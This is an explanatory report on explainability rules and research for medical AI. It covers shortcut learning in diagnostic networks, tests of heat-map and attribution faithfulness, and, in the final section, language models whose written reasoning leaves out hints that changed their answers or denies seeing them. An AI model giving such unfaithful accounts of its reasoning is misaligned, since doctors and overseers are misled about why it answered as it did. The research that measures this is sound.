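South Korea's duty to explain is broader, at least on paper. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, counts AI in medical devices among its "high-impact" uses. Article 34 requires businesses to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. They have to do so only as far as is technically possible. The maker of a deep network could therefore argue that nobody can yet give a faithful account of the main criteria behind its results.

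Texas requires much less. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, doctors may use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it produces, and they must tell patients that they use it. The law does not give patients a right to know why the AI gave its answer.

### A sepsis alert under EU and US rules

Suppose a company sells software that warns of sepsis. Every hour it reads each patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and blood results from the hospital record, and it pages a nurse when the estimated risk passes 60%. It estimates a 72% risk for a 64-year-old man recovering from bowel surgery.

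In the EU, the alert already counts as a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis normally needs assessment by an independent body, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The company must supply instructions that cover the alert's purpose, performance and risks. Because the alert needs independent assessment, it will also count as high-risk under the AI Act.

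From 2 August 2028, Article 13 would require the company to tell the hospital more about the AI. The company might report that the alert caught 80% of sepsis cases in tests at five hospitals, that one alert in four was correct, that nobody had tested it on children, and that it did worse when blood results were more than 12 hours old. Under Article 14, the company must design the product so that the nurse can dismiss an alert and stay aware of automation bias. Unless courts adopt the broader reading of Article 13, the company won't have to tell her why this man scored 72%.

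The man can't use Article 86 if the company sells the alert only for hospital wards. If it also sells the software for triage in emergency departments, that use falls under Annex III, and patients there could ask the hospital for an explanation. He probably can't use the GDPR right either, as long as the nurse examines him and makes her own decision.

In the United States, the alert fails the fourth criterion because sepsis can kill within hours. CITI Program, a provider of research training, lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of devices. The alert would also fail the first criterion if it used data from a continuous heart monitor. Even if the company adds an explanation to each alert, it has to meet the FDA's requirements for the device, including labelling on its uses, hazards and precautions. If a developer of certified health-record software supplies the alert,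 HTI-1 also requires the 31 source attributes until the withdrawal takes effect.

| Rule | When it applies to the ward alert | What the company must provide | Reason for one patient's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Now | Evidence for an independent assessor; instructions on purpose, performance and risks | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 | Test results, limits and data needs; a design that staff can oversee and override | Probably not |
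| FDA device rules | Now | Evidence that the FDA requires for the device; labelling on uses, hazards and precautions | No |
| HTI-1, if a certified developer supplies the alert | Until 28 December 2026 | 31 source attributes; risk management | No |

The American rules would favour more explanation for a less urgent decision. Suppose the company also made a planning tool that used only well-understood facts from the record to estimate a patient's risk of infection in the 90 days after an operation. That tool might qualify for the exemption or for the FDA's leniency towards single recommendations. To meet the fourth criterion in the way the FDA recommends, the company would show the surgeon which facts the tool had used for this patient, which were missing and, ideally, how the tool had applied its logic to the patient's data.

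## Errors found by looking inside medical models

Regulators mostly ask for test results, but a model can do well in tests and still be dangerous to use. To support this point, advocates of interpretable models or explanations often cite a few cases in which researchers examined how a model worked and found a serious mistake. The best-known case concerns pneumonia and asthma.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

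In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

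Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

The researchers judged the neural networks too risky for patients and chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight. They knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, for example if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment.

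The researchers found the asthma pattern by reading the rules and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. Nobody found it by looking inside a network, so the case is better evidence for building readable models than for adding explanations to black boxes.

### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with its separate curve for each input, to one of the project's datasets, which held 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. In outline, the model calculates:

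total = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Each f is one of the curves and gives the patient's score for one fact. A score above zero raises the risk and a score below zero lowers it. One extra point multiplies the odds of dying (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by about 2.7. The full model also has ten terms that each combine two facts, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can read these from a coloured grid.

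A doctor checks the model one graph at a time. The risk score for age is flat at about −0.25 until 50, then climbs to about +0.35 at 85, as she expects. On the asthma graph, the score for "yes" is lower than for "no". She knows this is medically wrong, so she can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk.

Suppose an 86-year-old with asthma has a temperature of 41.6°C and is otherwise average. The asthma scores are invented, and the others are close to those in the study.

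| | As trained | Asthma set to zero | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.10 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Age | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | −1.05 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| Probability of death | 26% | 32% | 39% |

The doctor can edit the score in seconds, but she has to choose the new value herself. It can't be estimated from the records, because they contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model might not remove the pattern, since the model could learn part of it from a related fact such as wheezing.

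In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently a code for "normal" or "not measured". Risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, but the researchers could not tell whether the second was real.

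Testing at another hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma error. If that hospital also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, fewer of them would die there too, and the prediction would look correct. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the same model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. The asthma case is therefore the strongest argument for inspection, because the mistake lay in how the hospital would use the prediction, not in its accuracy on past patients.

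Reading every graph becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. A doctor who saw only those would miss a term that wrongly lowered a patient's predicted risk, as asthma did in the first model.

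### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it gave false alarms on 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia from the first two hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana.

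About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUROC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two. Its heat maps highlighted the metal side markers in the corner of the image. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the markers would not have solved the problem.

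The best evidence that the pneumonia network relied on this shortcut came from an experiment that used no explanation method. Zech and colleagues built several training sets of equal size, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on their patients and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' patients but only 0.641 in Indiana.

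The network was never very good at telling patients apart within one hospital. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana does not show that it got worse when it moved. The Indiana figure is also uncertain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

In this case, outside testing revealed the fault and the heat maps helped illustrate it. Zech and colleagues warn that outside testing would miss some other shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could score well at every hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

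### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what the networks had learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work (Allen School, 2021).

The training data allowed the networks to learn shortcuts. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from journal figures and websites, while the more than 100,000 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance. (If that means half of the margin over chance, an AUROC of 0.98 would fall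 to 0.74.) Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, and simpler models did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. Because heat maps can mislead, the researchers tested whether the network relied on the side markers by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The marker from the positive image raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million. Only about four in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

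The low score in Spain was enough to show that the networks were unfit for use, but it could not have identified the shortcuts, as these experiments did. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that COVID-19 networks were accurate on X-rays from sources used in training but performed poorly on X-rays from new sources.

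DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because testing a model at other hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from a new hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that relied on sex would keep some of its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could use sex in this way, but not that the COVID-19 networks did. Their evidence supports examining models as well as testing them, but it doesn't show that every result needs an explanation.

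According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading images, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

### An audit of skin-image classifiers

In a collaboration with Stanford University, DeGrave and other researchers later examined five classifiers that judge whether a picture of a skin mark shows melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer (Allen School, *More than skin deep*, 2024). Academics and consumers were using such classifiers, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, although the FDA had not approved any image-based models for dermatology.

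Researchers produced counterfactual explanations by using a generative model to alter each picture of a skin mark until the classifier changed its answer. Dermatologists then described how the versions differed. Some changes affected the mark's pigment pattern, which dermatologists also use. Others affected the texture of the surrounding skin or the picture's colour balance.

Colour balance depends partly on the camera and the lighting, so photographs of the same mole under two lamps might get different answers. It is harder to judge whether relying on skin texture is a mistake, because sun damage changes the skin and also raises the risk of melanoma. The audit's list of influential features gives developers specific faults to investigate, but it doesn't show how many patients would get a wrong answer. To find that out, they would have to test the classifiers on pictures taken with different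 cameras and lighting.

### Epic's sepsis model

Researchers found one of the most consequential failures in hospital AI without looking inside the model. Epic, a health-record software company, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

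| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and detected only 33% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients it detected. Only 183 had not received them in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

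Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Outside testing therefore depends on agreement about who had the disease and when it began. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the model's first version.

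That version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression with fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A person could in principle follow such a model, so it was a black box mainly because Epic owned the formula. One input was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. An outsider with access to the formula might have questioned that input before any hospital switched on the alerts, but could not have worked out from the formula that the model would miss two-thirds of cases.

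Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow, and Epic can tune it to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The more complicated design may not be the reason, because Epic also changed how it trained the model.

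False alarms remain common. At a cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

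### How often inspection catches an error

The asthma and COVID-19 cases show that inspecting a model can catch a serious error. They don't show how often it does, because researchers have little reason to publish a paper about a model whose curves all looked sensible, and errors that every reader missed go unreported.

In the pneumonia project, the rules from the 1990s revealed only one of three suspect patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rules showed nothing unusual about chest pain or heart disease. Researchers did not notice that both appeared to lower the risk of death until they saw the curves of the later additive model.

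To measure a success rate, researchers would need models or datasets with known faults, so that they could count how many inspection found and how many testing at another hospital found. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a related method that uses "detective" models, each built to detect one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it, the dataset contains that shortcut. Using the detectives, the study found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 dataset but not in three others curated by medical professionals. The method can check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, but only for shortcuts someone has already thought of.

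## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model

DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between X-rays because they could not rely on their heat maps alone. Other researchers have tested explanation methods more systematically. Rudin says every post hoc explanation must contain errors, and these tests help show how serious those errors are. Some check whether an expert finds an explanation plausible, and others check whether it is faithful to the model. An explanation can also be useful, meaning it helps the user make a better decision.

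An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Suppose the network that scored the woman's chest X-ray 87% for pneumonia responded only to the side marker, and her doctor has already seen the haze in the right lung. A heat map that colours the haze is plausible, but it is unfaithful and shows the doctor nothing new. A printout of every calculation in the network is faithful, but it doesn't resemble medical reasoning and the doctor can't use it. A map that colours the top of the left lung by mistake is neither plausible nor faithful, but it could lead the doctor to find a small tumour there that she had missed.

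Only experiments with users can show whether explanations are useful in practice. Researchers can test the other two qualities on a computer.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Grad-CAM, one of the most common heat-map methods, works on convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns they have learned. The last scanning layer produces many small grids of numbers. Each grid records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, sets out the calculation:

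1. For each grid, work out how much the pneumonia score would change if each number in the grid rose slightly. The average of these changes is the grid's weight.
2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together, square by square.
3. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

In symbols, with A₁, A₂ and so on for the grids and w₁, w₂ for their weights:

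map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose there are only two patterns, haze with a weight of 0.5 and rib edges with a weight of −0.1. A square with a haze value of 2 and a rib-edge value of 3 totals 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the map colours it. A square with the same rib-edge value and no haze totals −0.3, so the map leaves it grey.

The method discards information at two points. A grey square may have counted against pneumonia or not counted at all, and the doctor can't tell which. The grids are also much coarser than the X-ray, so stretching them blurs the edges of the coloured area.

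### How a Shapley attribution divides the score

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, applies it to a model's inputs. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia from two signs, fever and low oxygen. The risk is 0.1 with neither sign, 0.2 with fever alone, 0.4 with low oxygen alone and 0.8 with both. For a patient with both signs, SHAP must divide the rise of 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8, between them.

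It adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one raises the risk:

| Order | Fever adds | Low oxygen adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Low oxygen first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

On its own, fever would add 0.10 and low oxygen would add 0.30. The remaining 0.30 arises only when both are present. The method splits it equally, so fever gets 0.25 and low oxygen gets 0.45.

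The shares are easy to misread. Fever's share was only 0.25, but if a nurse found that the thermometer was faulty and the patient had no fever, the model's estimate would fall by 0.40, from 0.8 to 0.4. The shares also depend on which patient the developer uses for comparison. If that patient had low oxygen but no fever, fever would get the whole difference of 0.40 and low oxygen would get nothing.

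Images make the calculation much larger. *Interpretable CRAM‑Enhanced Lightweight Dual‑Branch CNN for Real‑Time Breast Cancer Histopathology* describes software that divides a tissue image into about 50 patches and "removes" a patch by painting it an average colour. Fifty patches allow more than a thousand trillion combinations, so the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of them.

### Giving the network random weights

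A heat map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the network could only memorise them. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network had trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan related to the diagnosis.

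Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the simple gradient map, which colours each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the score. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper-looking maps, failed. Their maps of a bird hardly changed as the network's learned weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values became scrambled almost at once, but the bird's shape remained visible, so a person judging by eye could have thought the map was sound.

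These networks classified everyday photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, gave random weights to networks that read chest X-rays, using one collection for collapsed lung and another for pneumonia. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Five of the eight methods failed on collapsed lung and two on pneumonia. Five of the methods that both papers tested compare as follows:

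| Method | Everyday images, 2018 | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed every time. The reversals for Guided Backprop suggest that the result depends on the images and on how the testers measure similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) supports the idea that the images matter. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a method has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

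A pass is also weak evidence, because a method that coloured areas at random would produce a different map every time and so pass. The test is best for ruling methods out. Some designers of newer methods now use it on their own work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, describes a network designed to produce its own map, and reports that the map changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

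### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Another kind of test checks whether a heat map colours the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, published by Saporta, Gui and colleagues in October 2022, compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten conditions. All seven were worse than the radiologists at locating disease, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or complicated in shape, as expected of a method that works on a coarse grid. Its maps were better when the model was more confident.

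Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with a much lower standard. They averaged the areas that experts had marked in earlier patients to produce a single map, which they used for every patient. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it colours exactly the marked area.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
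| One fixed map for every patient | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |

On the pneumonia X-rays, seven of the eight methods did worse than the fixed map, which contained no information about the patient. Arun and colleagues recommend that doctors who want to know where the disease is use a network trained to locate it. However, such a network doesn't explain a score that came from a different network.

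These tests measure plausibility. If a map misses the disease, the method may have misrepresented the network, or it may have correctly shown that the network relied on something else. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a chest tube can help a network identify a collapsed lung although much of the tube lies outside the area that experts mark. XRAI was the best of the eight methods at finding disease, but its maps changed too little when the network's weights were randomized. A hospital that chose the method whose heat maps best matched radiologists' outlines would therefore have picked one that failed a test of whether its maps depended on the model.

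Scans made of many slices are harder still to explain. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from an older type of network without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper reports that attention maps from its own newer design, a transformer that assigns weights to different slices as part of its calculation, located disease better. This result does not show whether the attention weights determined the diagnosis.

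### When explanation methods disagree

If two methods explain the same output differently, at least one of them may be wrong. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (August 2026) reported that AI tools explaining cancer diagnoses "cannot agree on what matters most", but the underlying study, by Costa da Silva, found more agreement than this suggests.

He trained three networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using small square images of tissue from a public collection. He tested Grad-CAM, SHAP, Grad-CAM++ and two versions of LIME on each network. Grad-CAM++ weights individual squares of each grid separately. LIME hides random parts of an image thousands of times and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score.

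Costa da Silva measured plausibility as the area that both the map and a pathologist marked, divided by the area that either marked. He measured faithfulness by covering the pixels that each method ranked highest, a few more at each of 100 steps, and averaging the fall in the network's estimated probability of cancer. If the probability started at 0.9 and averaged 0.3 over the steps, the score would be 0.6.

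| Method | Overlap with pathologists (best network) | Average fall in probability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME on a square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Yesil Science concluded that developers must choose between explanations that look right and explanations that are true to the model, but the trade-off is mild, since Grad-CAM++ came first on one measure and second on the other. Costa da Silva compared the methods with each other and found that Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME were the most similar, with an overlap score of 0.71, while Grad-CAM and square-grid LIME were the least similar, at 0.52. For two coloured areas of the same size, those scores mean that they share 71% and 52% of their area. The methods highlight roughly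 the same places, but the boundaries differ considerably. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, similarly found that Grad-CAM and XRAI usually highlighted similar regions but sometimes diverged.

Costa da Silva measured overlap with pathologists only on cancerous squares that the network had classified correctly. The results therefore don't show how the maps look when the network misses a cancer, which is when a pathologist most needs a warning. He also argues that the networks had learned medically relevant features, because the more accurate ones produced maps closer to the pathologists' marks. However, he compared only three networks, all trained on the same data. In his faithfulness test, a half-covered tissue image is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the fall in probability may come from the strangeness of the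 image.

Arun and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same X-rays, from different random starting points, and compared the maps that each method produced for them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for collapsed lung ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad, which averages maps over slightly altered copies of the image, to 0.64 for XRAI. The two networks' maps could differ and still be faithful, because networks that perform equally well can rely on different features, as the Rashomon effect would suggest. But a doctor might be confused if the coloured area moved after a routine software update.

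Measures of faithfulness can disagree too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this to choices that the word "faithfulness" leaves open, including how exactly to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model and which comparisons would test that claim. For example, fever's share of 0.25 is exactly right as its average contribution over both orders, but wrong by 0.15 as a statement about what would happen if the fever were absent.

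Many researchers still don't measure whether explanations are true to the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of more than 100 studies, says the field must test the faithfulness of heat maps instead of judging them by whether they look reasonable. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) say that hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps pathologists use for whole slides are valid, and propose a framework for doing so. *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification* (October 2026) still relied on visual inspection because its images had no outlines of the lesions.

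### What feature attributions can fail to reveal

A doctor who sees that temperature added 12 points to a score might assume that a higher temperature would have added more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that she cannot safely assume this. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

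- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output for a comparison group, known as the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's share depends only on its own curve.

An invented example with one input shows why these properties cause trouble. Two models estimate the risk of pneumonia from temperature, with other facts held constant. The baseline is 37°C, and the patient's temperature is 39°C.

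| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 37°C (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 38.5°C | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 39°C (the patient) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 39.5°C | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Completeness requires the method to give temperature a share of 0.30 in both models, because 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Nobody could tell from that share which model the hospital was using, even though a half-degree rise in the patient's temperature would raise the predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B.

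Bilodeau and colleagues treat an inference from an attribution like a diagnostic test, with a sensitivity and a specificity. They show that for flexible models such as neural networks, a user who relies on attributions alone cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. This limit applies to questions such as whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model is sensitive to an input it should ignore. An attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the input. They cite researchers studying clinical trials who had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

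The theorem describes the worst case among all the models a flexible method could produce, and attributions may be more reliable for a hospital's actual model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attributions on eight standard datasets, and found that they can mislead there too. The theorem doesn't apply to models simple enough to be a weighted sum, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can also fail on very simple functions when inputs matter as a group, and proposes scoring groups of inputs. In the example of fever and low oxygen, such a method could report 0.10 for fever, 0.30 for low oxygen and 0.30 for the combination, so a doctor could see that the two signs together matter more than their separate effects.

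Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, which is to choose a specific question and run the model many times with the relevant input changed. For example, a developer can test whether a network uses the side marker by altering it on many X-rays and checking whether the scores change, much as DeGrave and colleagues did. This method can test only features the developer already suspects the network is using.

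### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model can give its reasons in fluent medical prose, often as a chain of thought, a series of steps that it writes before its answer. The prose is easy to check for medical sense, but the reasons in it may have had little to do with the answer. Researchers test for this by changing the question:

1. Ask the model a medical question and record its answer.
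2. Ask again with one thing added or altered, such as a hint or a detail about the patient.
3. Pick out the cases where the answer changed.
4. Check whether the new explanation mentions what was altered.

Suppose a chatbot suggests a heart attack for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A tester changes only "man" to "woman", and the chatbot now suggests anxiety, citing the character of the pain. This explanation is plausible, but it omits the patient's sex, which is what changed the answer.

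Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, used hints. They gave three commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then repeated them with a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named the right option, the models chose it almost every time. When it named a wrong one:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
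|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint | 65 points | 69 points | 74 points |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Most of these explanations would have given a doctor medical reasons for a wrong answer without showing where the answer came from. Claude's explanations were more open, but the model followed wrong hints about as often as the others did. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

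The hint in this experiment was unusually blunt because it stated which answer was correct. Models learn to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they accepted it. A referral letter in which the family doctor suspects heart failure would be closer to hospital practice. Afolabi and colleagues want future tests to use subtler hints and realistic errors, such as notes that mix up two patients. They also tried a subtler cue, showing the models three sample questions whose correct answer was always B. It had almost no effect, so there was almost no influence for the explanations to leave out. Ji and colleagues (2025) tested medical models with seven kinds of hint and found that no model combined high accuracy with resistance to misleading hints and openness about them.

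Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the details that the models did mention affected their answers. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, such as a symptom or a test result. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the stated reasons played no part in the answers, though they say the evidence is not definitive.

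A more innocent explanation is that exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from a fever, crackling breath sounds and a white patch on the X-ray would make the same diagnosis if someone hid the fever, but she would still be truthful in listing the fever as a reason. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one detail at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the details matter.

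Across all the questions, the deletions slightly lowered each model's accuracy. The paper reports that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this result depends on the counting method. It compares the share of deletions that corrected an answer when it was originally wrong with the share that spoiled an answer when it was originally right. ChatGPT originally got only eight questions wrong, so its share of corrections is based on those eight.

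*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits one influence may still be accurate about the others, which would make it incomplete rather than false. This defence is weaker when the omitted influence reversed the answer. It fails in some cases described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), where models wrote that they saw no hint in the question although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

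Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases and checked a sample by hand, a method that could miss subtle acknowledgements. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used another language model to judge this, partly because an explanation can contain the word "hint" without showing that the hint influenced the reasoning.

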